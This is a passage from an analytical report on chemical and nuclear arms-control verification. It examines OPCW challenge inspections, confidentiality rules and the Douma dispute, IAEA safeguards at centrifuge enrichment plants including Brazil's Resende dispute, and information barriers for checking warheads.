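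The inspectors can start at the perimeter while the argument continues. They watch the exits, check departing vehicles, and take air, soil and waste-water samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide. The inspection itself can last up to 84 hours, day and night, unless the host agrees to a longer one.

The requesting country can also send an observer, whom the host may refuse. Hosts have some reason to worry about observers, who do not have the inspectors' duty to protect confidential information. In a British rehearsal, someone playing the observer had instructions to collect intelligence, and the hosts confined him to a small room. He responded by calling a press conference to accuse them of hiding essential information.

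### What the host may cover

A host that wants to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons can use several methods listed in paragraph 48 of Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- put shrouds over displays, stores and equipment, including computers and electronics;
- log off computers and turn off instruments that display data;
- restrict sample analysis to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals or the products they break down into;
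- let inspectors choose only a certain number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms and objects inside a sensitive building;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

The host must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The treaty also bars a host from using its right to protect national security to conceal a violation.

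Random selection is the easiest of these methods to quantify. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and one contains a weapons workshop. Inspectors who don't know which one may choose five buildings, which gives them a 25 percent chance of finding it. If two buildings contain workshops, the chance of missing both is 15/20 × 14/19, or about 55 percent, so the inspectors have about a 45 percent chance of finding at least one. Choosing ten buildings raises the chances to 50 percent for one workshop and about 76 percent for at least one of two.

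A company with a trade secret in one building faces the same 25 percent risk that inspectors will enter it. The method is useful because a modest risk can deter a cheat who would lose a lot if caught. In the earlier example, a 20 percent chance of detection was enough. Inspectors could achieve this by entering four of the 20 buildings, if they always recognised a weapons workshop. If they recognised it only half the time, they would have to enter eight.

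If the host widened the perimeter to take in 40 buildings and still let inspectors choose only five, their chance of finding a single workshop by random choice would fall to 12.5 percent. The experts at Tucker's meeting expected some hosts to try this. Inspectors with good intelligence can do much better, because the treaty lets them choose the buildings themselves.

### Rehearsals

Governments tested these rules before and after the treaty took effect. By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had rehearsed challenge inspections. John Walker, a British Foreign Office official, told the workshop that the most important lesson from his government's trials at its own sites was that hosts could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive.

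Other British lessons concerned how hosts should behave. Hosts who did not know an answer did better to find out than to guess. Inspectors were more willing to believe hosts about secret matters when the hosts were open about matters that were not secret, but they grew suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful, because they felt they were being led.

The rehearsals also exposed problems for the inspectors. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three-quarters of what they heard. At one commercial chemical plant, the shift changed during the exercise and dozens of vehicles drove out at once. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums. Under the treaty, they could not have searched employees' private cars anyway. American military sites gave some of the worst briefings, because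 their staff tried to tell the inspectors as little as possible.

These exercises are good evidence that an honest host can protect its secrets and still give inspectors something useful. They are weaker evidence that inspectors can detect cheating, because the British hosts had no weapons programme to conceal and the exercises usually involved only about ten inspectors. The organisers of the workshop assumed that the OPCW would need 30 for their fictional 700-acre industrial complex. In this scenario, the inspectors had trouble finding seats on commercial flights, so the experts suggested sending a small advance party to watch the gates.

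### Why nobody has asked for one

No country had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Some countries had made accusations without requesting one. Before the 2002 workshop, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay.

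The voting rule strongly favours the country making the request, so it is not the obstacle. Routine inspections partly explain why there have been no challenge inspections. The Office of Technology Assessment predicted in 1993 that governments would not "waste" a challenge on a plant that inspectors could already visit. But that does not explain why nobody has used one at an undeclared site, the procedure's main purpose.

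Tucker gave several political reasons why a government might hesitate to request an inspection. It may have to reveal how it learned about the suspicious site, and the accused country may retaliate by demanding an inspection in return. The fear of retaliation is another form of the trade-off between transparency and security.

Requesting an inspection could also backfire. Inspectors are unlikely to find shells filled with nerve agent, and may find only unexplained inconsistencies. If they find nothing, the accused country can cite that as proof of innocence. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that this problem gets worse the longer governments go without using the procedure, because the first inspection will attract more attention and governments will expect more of it.

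Governments have also investigated in other ways. In the decade before July 2025, the OPCW sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain in connection with the use or threatened use of chemical weapons. Syria was the most obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. In April 2018, government helicopters dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) later examined the possibility of such a request.

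These missions help explain why nobody challenged Syria, but the accusations against Iran and the United States came before them. Fear of retaliation and of an embarrassing result is a more convincing explanation for why those earlier accusations led to no challenge. Trade secrets seem less likely to have been the main obstacle, because companies already admit routine inspectors and the most sensitive targets for a challenge are military.

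Lack of practice has left some basic arrangements incomplete. As of May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not told the OPCW where an inspection team should enter the country, though the treaty requires them to. For 107 members, there was no record of which radio frequencies inspectors could use. The OPCW said it had maintained its readiness, and it continues to train inspectors for challenge inspections. But the protective measures in paragraph 48 have never been tested in a real challenge inspection, in which one government accuses another of cheating.

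### Whether a cheat could hide behind the rules

A cheat can use the same covers and delays as an honest company, and could start before the inspectors arrive. If the host gets the minimum 12 hours' warning and then takes the full 108 hours to grant access, it has 120 hours, or five days, after learning which site is under suspicion. A Schedule 3 plant gets the same notice for a routine visit.

Inspectors may not reach the perimeter until 36 hours after landing. Until then, the host is supposed to record the vehicles that leave, starting no later than 12 hours after the inspectors land. The OPCW considered this procedure "utterly lacking in credibility", according to Tucker. Even once inspectors are at the gates, employees can carry documents out in private cars. Removing a production line, or every trace of its waste from the surrounding soil, would be much harder. Inspectors can also compare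 purchase orders, overtime sheets and production logs, so a cheat would have to make several sets of records agree.

A host that shrouds equipment must make "every reasonable effort" to offer other evidence about what is underneath, which makes shrouds less useful for cheating. If the British are right that some form of access is always possible, a host that refuses all access to a building gives inspectors reason to suspect it. But "every reasonable effort" has no fixed meaning. The host decides how much of a shroud to lift, and the inspectors can object but cannot lift it themselves.

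The restriction on sample analysis is a more serious gap. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a schedule, yet a host can limit the analysis to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. The Novichok nerve agents were not on any schedule until June 2020, more than two years after an attacker used one to poison Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Britain. Until then, a host could have let inspectors take a sample containing Novichok and still insisted on an analysis not designed to report it.

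Adding chemicals to the test list helps inspectors detect only agents that governments already know about. Testing for every chemical would detect more, but would also reveal what else the plant makes. A possible compromise is to test for chemical features that nerve agents share, although some pesticides might also set off the test.

Syria shows that a government can hide weapons without needing any of these protections. It joined the treaty in 2013, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of the stockpile it declared. But Koblentz recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that Bashar al-Assad's government continued to use chemical weapons. After Assad fell, the new authorities helped inspectors search sites the old government had not declared. AFP reported in *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) that they had found dozens of chemical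 munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets.

Even with a cooperative government, the search was slow. In 2025, the OPCW and the Syrian authorities postponed a visit to one military base because nobody could guarantee the inspectors' safety, and the visit took place only in late January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). Assad had relied on leaving things out of the declaration, and limiting what hosts may cover during an inspection would not have corrected that. A challenge inspection might have helped if another government had known where to request one.

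A lack of money now limits both kinds of inspection. In November 2026 the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that it was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) attributes the shortfall mainly to unpaid American contributions. Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency, quoted Dallafior as saying that planned operations would have to stop on 1 December if the money did not arrive soon. The workshop's organisers had anticipated a similar problem in 2002, with a scenario in which the OPCW could pay for a challenge inspection only by cancelling some of that year's routine visits to chemical plants.

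## Protecting information after inspectors have seen it

Shrouds and limits on sampling keep some secrets from inspectors, but inspectors can't check a chemical plant without learning something about it. They must handle that knowledge under the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on confidential information and the OPCW (2017) Policy on Confidentiality, a revision of rules that member governments adopted in 1997.

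### What inspectors may keep

The rule to request only the minimum information binds individual inspectors as well as the organisation. Under the annex, OPCW inspectors may not record anything they come across by accident that is unrelated to compliance. The policy defines information broadly enough to include chemicals in dust or on a filter, so inspectors may have to change their clothes, clean their equipment or even leave it at the plant. If they collect something irrelevant anyway, they must return it or destroy it under the inspected country's supervision.

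These rules offer less protection when the secret is relevant to the inspection. For example, a company may offer only a range for its yield when the inspectors want the exact figure. Once the inspectors have a fact, the inspected country can object to including it in the preliminary findings, but the inspectors can include it if they still consider it relevant after hearing the objections.

When the OPCW grades confidential information, it considers both the damage that disclosure could do and the advantage it could give someone else. The two usually go together, because a rival gains at the owner's expense. But if a company has abandoned a process, a leak might do the company no harm and still save a newcomer years of work. The policy defines its three levels only in terms of damage, so officials have no scale for grading a secret like this.

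| Level | Effect of a leak on the treaty, a country, a company or a person | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm | General reports on verification, routine correspondence |
| Protected | Possibly substantial damage | Unpublished information about production processes, inspection reports |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Process flow diagrams, samples and their results, lists of customers and what each one buys |

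The country that supplies the information chooses its confidentiality level. That level applies indefinitely unless the country sets an end date, and the OPCW can't lower it without the country's written consent. Governments therefore have little reason to choose a low level.

### Who may read it

OPCW employees may see confidential information only for a reason connected with their duties, whatever their rank. The organisation must record each time they consult it. They also need case-by-case written permission to see Highly Protected material. The OPCW must give a government at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about its territory.

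Employees sign secrecy agreements that cover their time at the OPCW and the five years afterwards. The annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no time limit. Neither duty stops a former inspector from taking a job at a chemical company. If that company later improved its process, a rival would struggle to show that the idea came from an inspection of its plant rather than from the inspector's general experience.

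The OPCW has less control over what governments do with the information. Every member routinely receives the other members' declarations, however confidential, so that it can judge whether they are complying. A figure that most OPCW employees are not allowed to see can therefore reach officials in the country where the company's main competitor is based. Those officials should protect it as they would a comparable secret of their own, but standards differ between countries. This helps explain why the American chemical industry wanted to declare production in broad ranges.

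A government can also disclose information deliberately. In April 2018 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of the Skripals. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026), Lavrov said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent, and suggested that BZ rather than Novichok had poisoned them. The OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ came from a control sample it had included to test the laboratory. Lavrov's claim was hard to assess because the rest of the report was secret, and the OPCW had to reveal more about its methods to correct him.

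The OPCW normally gives the public very little information. Even unclassified information stays private until the OPCW clears it for release. The director-general may publish general information about how the treaty is working, facts about the organisation, and unclassified information about a country that has agreed to its release. The OPCW needs a country's written consent to release confidential information which that country supplied.

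### After a suspected leak

The director-general must investigate if a member government alleges a breach, or if there are reasonable grounds to believe someone has broken the rules. A company can't demand an investigation, so it has to persuade its government to complain. Any unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach, whatever the motive and even if it does no harm. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure also violates the rules.

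While the investigation continues, the OPCW can suspend suspected employees, stop their pay or deny them access to certain information. The director-general then writes a full report for the people and governments involved, and a version without the secrets for any other member that asks. Former employees can face a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of benefits such as money from the staff provident fund. In serious cases, the director-general can lift an employee's immunity so that a national court can hear the case.

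If a government appears responsible, the policy requires it to help the investigation and take appropriate legal action, possibly against its own officials. The director-general can also take the matter to the Executive Council.

Some disputes can go to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 seats, four for each of five regions. The members' annual Conference appoints commissioners for two-year terms. According to the OPCW, they serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and for no more than three terms in a row. The Conference filled only 19 seats for 2023 to 2025.

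The commission can hear a dispute over a breach that involves both a member government and the OPCW, a dispute that the Conference refers to it, or one that two governments choose to bring. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it recommends next steps, which are not binding. It can make a binding decision only if the dispute is between two governments and both have agreed to accept one.

The commission meets every year, and it elected a former Romanian ambassador as its chair at the meeting described in OPCW (2018). The OPCW's public description of the commission doesn't mention any disputes the commission has heard. Governments probably know how many there have been, because the commission has to report its cases to the Conference.

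If the number is zero, no government has pursued a dispute that far. That would be mildly reassuring, since a government with strong evidence of a damaging leak would have some reason to use the procedure. But secrets could still have leaked. Companies can't bring cases and may never discover a theft, and a government may see little point in seeking a recommendation that the other side can ignore. A leak by an employee may also end in disciplinary action, without a dispute between a government and the OPCW.

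### What a company could recover

Suppose an OPCW inspector visits an American plant, memorises an unusual process design and sells it to a foreign competitor. Two years later the competitor is selling the same product at a lower price, and the design's value to the American company has fallen from $30 million to $10 million.

The treaty gives the company no way to recover the $20 million. The OPCW is not liable for what its inspectors disclose, and its policy leaves compensation to national law. The OPCW could punish the inspector, but that would not compensate the company. If the company sued the inspector, immunity could block the case. The director-general should consider lifting immunity only for a serious breach, after establishing who was responsible and that the breach caused damage. Even if immunity were lifted, few inspectors could pay $20 million.

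Congress gave American companies a better option in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The act treats what the inspector did as if the US government had taken the company's property for a public purpose. The company can therefore claim compensation from the government, which can't invoke its usual immunity from lawsuits. Taxpayers pay for this, but they also benefit from the treaty.

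The company must tell the State Department at least a year before filing the claim, and American officials have to spend that year seeking redress through diplomacy and other means. In court, the company must first present evidence that, unless rebutted, would support a finding that an OPCW official disclosed its information. The government then has to disprove the claim.

This shift helps with the usual difficulty of proving theft. The court must consider, among other things, whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection, so the competitor's new product would itself be evidence. The government might reply that one of the company's own employees sold the design, which is plausible given how often employees featured in the 1992 survey of thefts. But it would need evidence, and might find the leak as hard to trace as the company did.

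If the company won, it might recover about $20 million, although the act contains no formula for calculating the loss. It could also sue the foreign competitor in an American court, but a judgment might be hard to collect if the competitor had no property in the United States.

The government would then try to get its money back. The act requires sanctions lasting at least ten years, including a ban on loans from American banks, against the inspector and any foreign company that knowingly helped with the leak. The president can suspend these sanctions if the offender compensates the government in full. A foreign government that helped would face sanctions for at least five years, which the president could waive for national security reasons. The United States would also refuse entry to an inspector who had wilfully leaked the design, along with any spouse and minor children.

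The U.S. Code also allows up to five years in prison for wilful disclosure by American officials or OPCW employees. However, immunity could again prevent the prosecution of an OPCW employee unless the director-general lifted it.

The right to compensation covers leaks by OPCW and American officials, but it does not clearly help a company whose production figures are leaked by another government that receives declarations. Companies outside the United States depend on their own countries' laws.

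### Secrecy and scrutiny after Douma

Confidentiality rules can also protect an inspectorate from criticism. The OPCW and its critics disagree about whether this happened in the investigation of the 2018 Douma attack.

In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon in Douma. Two months later a website published an internal document in which Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, argued that two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air. Defenders of the Syrian government took this as proof that rebels had staged the attack. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped draft the mission's interim report before leaving the OPCW, also objected to the final report.

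OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) sets out the organisation's allegations against the two men, whom it calls Inspectors A and B. Outside investigators found that Henderson had consulted university professors after the team leader told him not to contact outsiders. He had also given them a USB drive containing Highly Protected material. They found that Whelan had continued to discuss such material with OPCW employees after he left, including some who had no need to know it. The investigators did not find enough evidence that either man had sent the document to the website. They noted that both had stopped working on the case about seven months before the final report, and so had missed most of the analysis.

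Whelan (2026) describes trying to raise his concerns inside the OPCW. In March 2019 he wrote to the director-general, Fernando Arias, that the final report had left out the opinion of German toxicologists, who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. Arias replied in June by reminding Whelan of his secrecy agreement. When Whelan then wrote to two former colleagues, Arias's chief of cabinet passed on instructions "to not engage with this person". Arias later barred him from the organisation for life.

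Whelan appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. Both Whelan and Al-Bab, which strongly disagrees with him about Douma, report that he won. According to Al-Bab, the judges ruled in late 2025 that the OPCW had not followed due process. They awarded him 20,000 of the 350,000 euros he had sought, and did not consider whether the attack had taken place. Whelan says they also ordered the OPCW to reverse the sanction.

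Accounts disagree about what else the case revealed. ScheerPost's *OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons probe* (2026), which takes Whelan's side, reports that the OPCW admitted concealing the toxicologists' contribution. Al-Bab argues that the final report addressed most of the material critics thought the OPCW had suppressed, and that Whelan's own draft had not ruled out a chemical attack. In 2023 another OPCW team attributed the attack to at least one Syrian air force helicopter.

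The ruling supports Whelan's complaint about how the OPCW punished him, but it is not evidence that anyone staged the attack. It also shows how much power the rules give the director-general, who could open an investigation into critics of the OPCW's own report, decide who needed to know the evidence, and choose the penalty. Because Whelan had already left, Arias did not have to ask the OPCW's disciplinary committee for a recommendation. The tribunal was an outside check, but by Whelan's account the dispute took six years.

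The policy also allows the OPCW to classify information if disclosing it would damage the treaty's credibility. That could cover information whose release would threaten inspections, but also evidence of an embarrassing mistake. In 2020 the OPCW called the two men's breaches serious partly because people had used Henderson's document to question the organization's competence and credibility.

The mission had good reasons for some of its secrecy, such as protecting witnesses in a war zone. It also withheld the names of the experts it consulted, to prevent outside interference. But Al-Bab, which defends the OPCW's findings, argues that the lack of transparency left the organisation open to criticism and let activists invent their own explanations. The OPCW might have avoided some of this by publishing the toxicologists' objections without naming them and explaining why it reached a different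 conclusion.

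## Nuclear inspections of secret processes and objects

A chemical company can usually show inspectors its reactors and cover a few gauges, but the owner of a uranium enrichment plant wants to hide the machines themselves. Other governments want them hidden too, because the design would help anyone trying to build a bomb. Nuclear warheads pose a harder problem, because inspectors may one day have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without seeing it.

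### Why centrifuge designs are secret

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90 percent. A gas centrifuge raises the percentage by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, as Laughter (2009) explains in *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs*. Each centrifuge raises it only slightly, so a plant connects many of them in a "cascade", where each stage feeds slightly richer gas to the next.

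Enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. Of every thousand atoms in natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant must remove 800 of the other atoms to reach the 3.5 percent uranium-235 used in reactor fuel, but only about 190 more to reach the 90 percent used in bombs. Boyer (2014) calculated in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that a plant has done 63 percent of the work for bomb material by the time it has reactor fuel. Centrifuge plants are also easy to hide. By Boyer's figures, the machines are one to three metres tall and use about a fiftieth of the electricity of gaseous diffusion, the older method.

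A company with a better centrifuge can sell enrichment more cheaply, and some of the advantage comes from small parts such as bearings. Early centrifuges failed because nobody could make bearings that were reliable at high speeds, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, solved this by combining pivot and magnetic bearings. After his release in 1956, American intelligence agents intercepted him, and he eventually agreed to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. His work led to a new generation of centrifuges in the United States and in Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which enrich uranium jointly through the company Urenco.

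One engineer had carried the technology across the Cold War divide, which is a good reason to worry about what an inspector might remember. It later also spread through theft and sale. Squassoni and Fite recount in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted in 2004 to supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### Getting into the cascade hall

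The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets. Greco notes that the agency's standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons also limits it to the minimum information it needs about a plant. The agreement lets those states refuse individual inspectors as well.

These promises did not get inspectors into the cascade hall, the room where the centrifuges run. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a former IAEA negotiator recalls inspectors asking to enter the hall at Almelo in the Netherlands: "They say you cannot enter. All hell breaks loose." Inspectors could check the uranium going in and out, but from outside the hall they could not rule out that the plant was enriching uranium further than declared.

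One alternative was to keep inspectors out permanently and monitor everything that entered or left the hall. The IAEA wrote in 1985 that this would be complex, costly and intrusive. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology had begun looking for a better approach. The United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* describes the aim as credible inspection that would also protect sensitive information and limit the burden on operators.

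The three Urenco countries could not agree among themselves. In *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, Walker (2017) reconstructs the talks from government documents. By late 1981, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the IAEA over Almelo. Walker concludes that the partnership probably slowed the talks but was still worthwhile, because joint ownership itself helped limit the spread of the technology.

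The project finished in February 1983. Its participants accepted "limited-frequency unannounced access", under which the operator must let inspectors into the cascade hall within two hours of a request. Laughter explains that the participants considered two hours long enough to put away proprietary items but too short to remove all evidence of cheating. Inspectors would make 4 to 12 such visits a year to plants with an enrichment capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. The number depended on how quickly the operator could rearrange the plant and make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb.

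Inside the hall, inspectors compare the pipes with drawings or photographs, including the places where pipes pass through the walls. They can also measure radiation, take gas samples at certain points and put seals on valves. To make bomb material, an operator would normally connect fewer centrifuges side by side and more one after another, which changes the pipework. The compromise was possible because the evidence is mostly in the pipes rather than in the centrifuges, which hold most of the commercial secrets.

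The project also limited what the instruments would show. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*, a 1987 conference paper, describes a "go/no-go" test that checks whether the gas is below 20 percent uranium-235, the upper limit for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors can confirm that the plant is not making bomb material without knowing the exact percentage.

The IAEA was still using these visits in 2019, when it published *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*. The guide advises operators to plan fixed inspection routes that hide proprietary equipment but let inspectors see the necessary piping. It advises them to consider curtains or covers only if restricting access to an area cannot protect the secrets in it.

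### How much the visits can catch

In an example the IAEA gave in 1985, inspecting a plant took 116 inspector-days a year. Twelve visits to the hall took 12 of those days, and inspectors spent most of the rest checking uranium cylinders and their records.

Boyer's estimates for Iran's Natanz plant indicate what a dozen short visits can achieve. In 2014 he calculated that the plant could turn uranium enriched to 3.5 percent into enough material for one bomb in 117 days. Enrichment to about 19 percent would take the first 104 days, and the rest only 13. If visits fall on random days and inspectors always recognise what they see, the chance that no visit falls during the work is as follows.

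| What the operator does | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from reactor fuel, 117 days | 21% | 1% |
| Starts from 19 percent uranium, 13 days | 86% | 65% |

Twelve visits would almost certainly catch an operator who started with ordinary fuel, but would probably miss one who already had a stock of uranium enriched to 19 percent. This is why Squassoni and Fite say that a plant enriching uranium to even 20 percent would need much more intrusive inspections. The calculation leaves out other checks. Since 1996, inspectors have wiped surfaces in cascade halls for traces of uranium enriched beyond the declared level, which may reveal what happened between visits.

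The method is weaker against an operator who secretly makes extra reactor fuel, because the operator can bring in undeclared uranium and take the product away without changing the pipes. Squassoni and Fite report critics' complaint that the IAEA does not check how much each centrifuge can enrich, so an operator can understate the plant's capacity and secretly use the rest.

Even a small understatement of a plant's capacity would matter. If a plant declared 100,000 separative work units a year but its centrifuges could really produce 10 percent more, the hidden 10,000 units could, by Boyer's figures, make enough reactor-grade uranium for almost three bombs, though a secret plant would have to enrich it further. Inspectors could rule this out if they knew the centrifuges' true performance, but that is among the facts a centrifuge company most wants to keep from competitors. The same problem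 arises with yields at chemical plants.

Researchers at Los Alamos argued in *Analysis of the effectiveness of gas centrifuge enrichment plants advanced safeguards* that the IAEA needed better methods to detect undeclared production. One remedy is to have operators enter records in an electronic "mailbox" before they know when inspectors will come. Inspectors can then arrive at random times and compare the entries with the cylinders on site, without examining any centrifuges. According to the IAEA, this approach can also require fewer inspection days.

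### Undeclared sites and managed access

None of these checks covers a plant that the government has not declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the IAEA's older system, which was designed around declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments strengthened the system in response.

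The main result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can choose to accept. It gives the IAEA access to more places, generally at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site for another reason. Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for weapons, or to meet safety and security rules. The state can tell the IAEA in advance where it expects to need managed access, so inspectors can know before they arrive that some equipment may be covered.

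Article 7 also limits what the state can hide, because the arrangements must still allow the IAEA to provide credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The preamble to Britain's protocol requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets". These two duties can conflict, and the text does not specify how much an inspector must see for an assurance to be credible.

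### Brazil's covered centrifuges

Brazil had not accepted the Additional Protocol when it quarrelled with the IAEA over this question in 2004. It was finishing an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, for a state-owned company that used centrifuges designed by the navy. Brazil said its centrifuge had two magnetic bearings instead of the usual one, and that this gave it a significant commercial advantage.

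Brazil put panels about two metres high around the centrifuges. The IAEA wanted full visual access to the hall to make sure nobody was diverting uranium to a weapons programme. Under the Hexapartite rules, the operator would have had two hours to hide anything sensitive before each visit, but Brazil reportedly considered that too little time. In April, inspectors had to stay near the plant and watch uranium arriving and leaving, according to Arms Control Today, the magazine of the Arms Control Association.

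When the dispute became public that month, Brazil's science ministry denied that it was hindering inspectors. Agência Brasil reported that the science minister, Eduardo Campos, called speculation about the country's peaceful intentions unacceptable. A senior diplomat argued in the press report *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility* that inspectors did not need to see the centrifuges, because they could test the surroundings and the uranium entering and leaving the machines. The diplomat accused the IAEA of having political motives for insisting on seeing them.

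In the autumn, Brazil offered to lower the panels enough to reveal the tubes running to and from the centrifuges. On 19 October, inspectors saw the pipes and valves while the rest stayed covered. Campos announced after another visit in November that the IAEA had verified the plant's design. The agency's spokeswoman replied that it was still assessing how it would inspect the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*.

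The two sides settled soon afterwards, ending a dispute that had lasted months, according to Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Squassoni and Fite give the apparent terms. Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first of the plant's four modules, but had to redesign the centrifuge casings for the others, presumably so that the casings would hide the bearings without panels. The IAEA would add seals, cameras or similar measures where uranium gas entered and left the cascades. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006, according to Morrison in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

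Critics gave several reasons for suspicion. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out that Brazil had repeatedly refused full access while declining to sign the Additional Protocol. Some observers calculated that Resende could make enough highly enriched uranium for six bombs a year, which Brazil angrily denied. The figure is plausible as an estimate of capacity. Laughter lists the plant's full capacity as 120,000 units a year, so if its four modules were equal, each could do 30,000. By Boyer's rule of thumb that one bomb takes about 5,000 units, one module could produce enough for about six bombs a year. But every commercial enrichment plant has a similar potential, and many are far larger.

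The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that the panels were more likely to be hiding where the design came from. In 1996, Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, who had worked for a German company that developed centrifuges for Urenco. Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling blueprints to Iraq, and there was evidence that he and other experts had helped Brazil too. Other critics said Urenco had tried a design with two bearings and abandoned it as inefficient, which would make it strange to protect. Nobody outside Brazil could check this, because the secrecy also hid how well the machines worked.

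If the critics were right, the panels concealed a theft from another company, but not necessarily a weapons programme. An inspector who recognised a stolen Urenco part would have learned something important about how centrifuge technology was spreading. But the IAEA's immediate task was the narrower one of finding out whether the plant was making what its operators said it made. For that, seeing the pipes mattered more than seeing the bearings, and the settlement let inspectors see the pipes.

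Squassoni and Fite saw no reason to doubt Brazil's commitment to remaining without nuclear weapons, although it had run a secret nuclear programme before 1990. The risk was that a government with worse intentions could ask for the same panels, and Iran's secret centrifuge programme had recently come to light. The settlement was less useful as a precedent because it let Brazil cover only the first module, and only until it had better casings.

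### Objects that inspectors may not see

Inspectors cannot separate what they need to check in a warhead from what must stay secret. The mass, shape and composition of its nuclear material are the best proof that it is real, but they are also the secret design.

American and Soviet negotiators mostly avoided the problem by limiting missiles and bombers instead. The INF Treaty required the host to show that a covered object at a missile base was not a banned missile. The host could lift part of the cover or let inspectors weigh or measure the object, though according to Greco, only the host could operate the measuring devices. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, hosts could refuse to open any container less than two metres long, wide or high.

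Size helps inspectors identify tanks and missiles, but a container of the right size and weight for a warhead might be full of lead. Under a treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads, a country could cheat by handing over fakes and keeping the real ones. The UK-Norway Initiative (2012) describes three exercises between 2008 and 2010 in which Britain and Norway rehearsed inspections under an imaginary treaty, with a "Kingdom of Torland" as the nuclear-armed state. The exercises were meant to test equipment and procedures for checking warheads without letting inspectors learn how they work.

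An information barrier is one proposed solution. This device measures the radiation coming from a closed container and analyses the result on an internal computer. It shows the inspector only a green light for yes or a red light for no, then erases the measurement.

The computer can check for agreed attributes, such as more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. This reveals little, but a fake containing enough weapons-grade plutonium would also pass. Alternatively, the computer can compare the radiation with a stored recording from a warhead known to be real. This test is stricter, but the device has to keep a secret recording between inspections.

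Both sides have to trust the device. The host worries that the inspector has hidden a memory chip or a transmitter in it that could retain or send out secret measurements, while the inspector worries that the host has altered it to show green whenever someone presses a hidden switch. Whichever side supplies the device, the other has a reason to distrust it.

They could reduce this problem by building ten identical devices and letting the inspector choose one to use and several others to take home and open. If the host had altered only one device, the inspector would have a 10 percent chance of using it, and altering all ten would risk discovery when the inspector opened some of them. But inspectors can never open the device they used, because the host will not let it leave after it has measured a warhead. Opening the others helps only if experts can spot the alteration, and a modern chip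 has too many parts for them to be sure. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser therefore built an information barrier in 2019 around a processor from the 1970s, because people can examine such a simple chip much more thoroughly.

### A measurement that never records the secret

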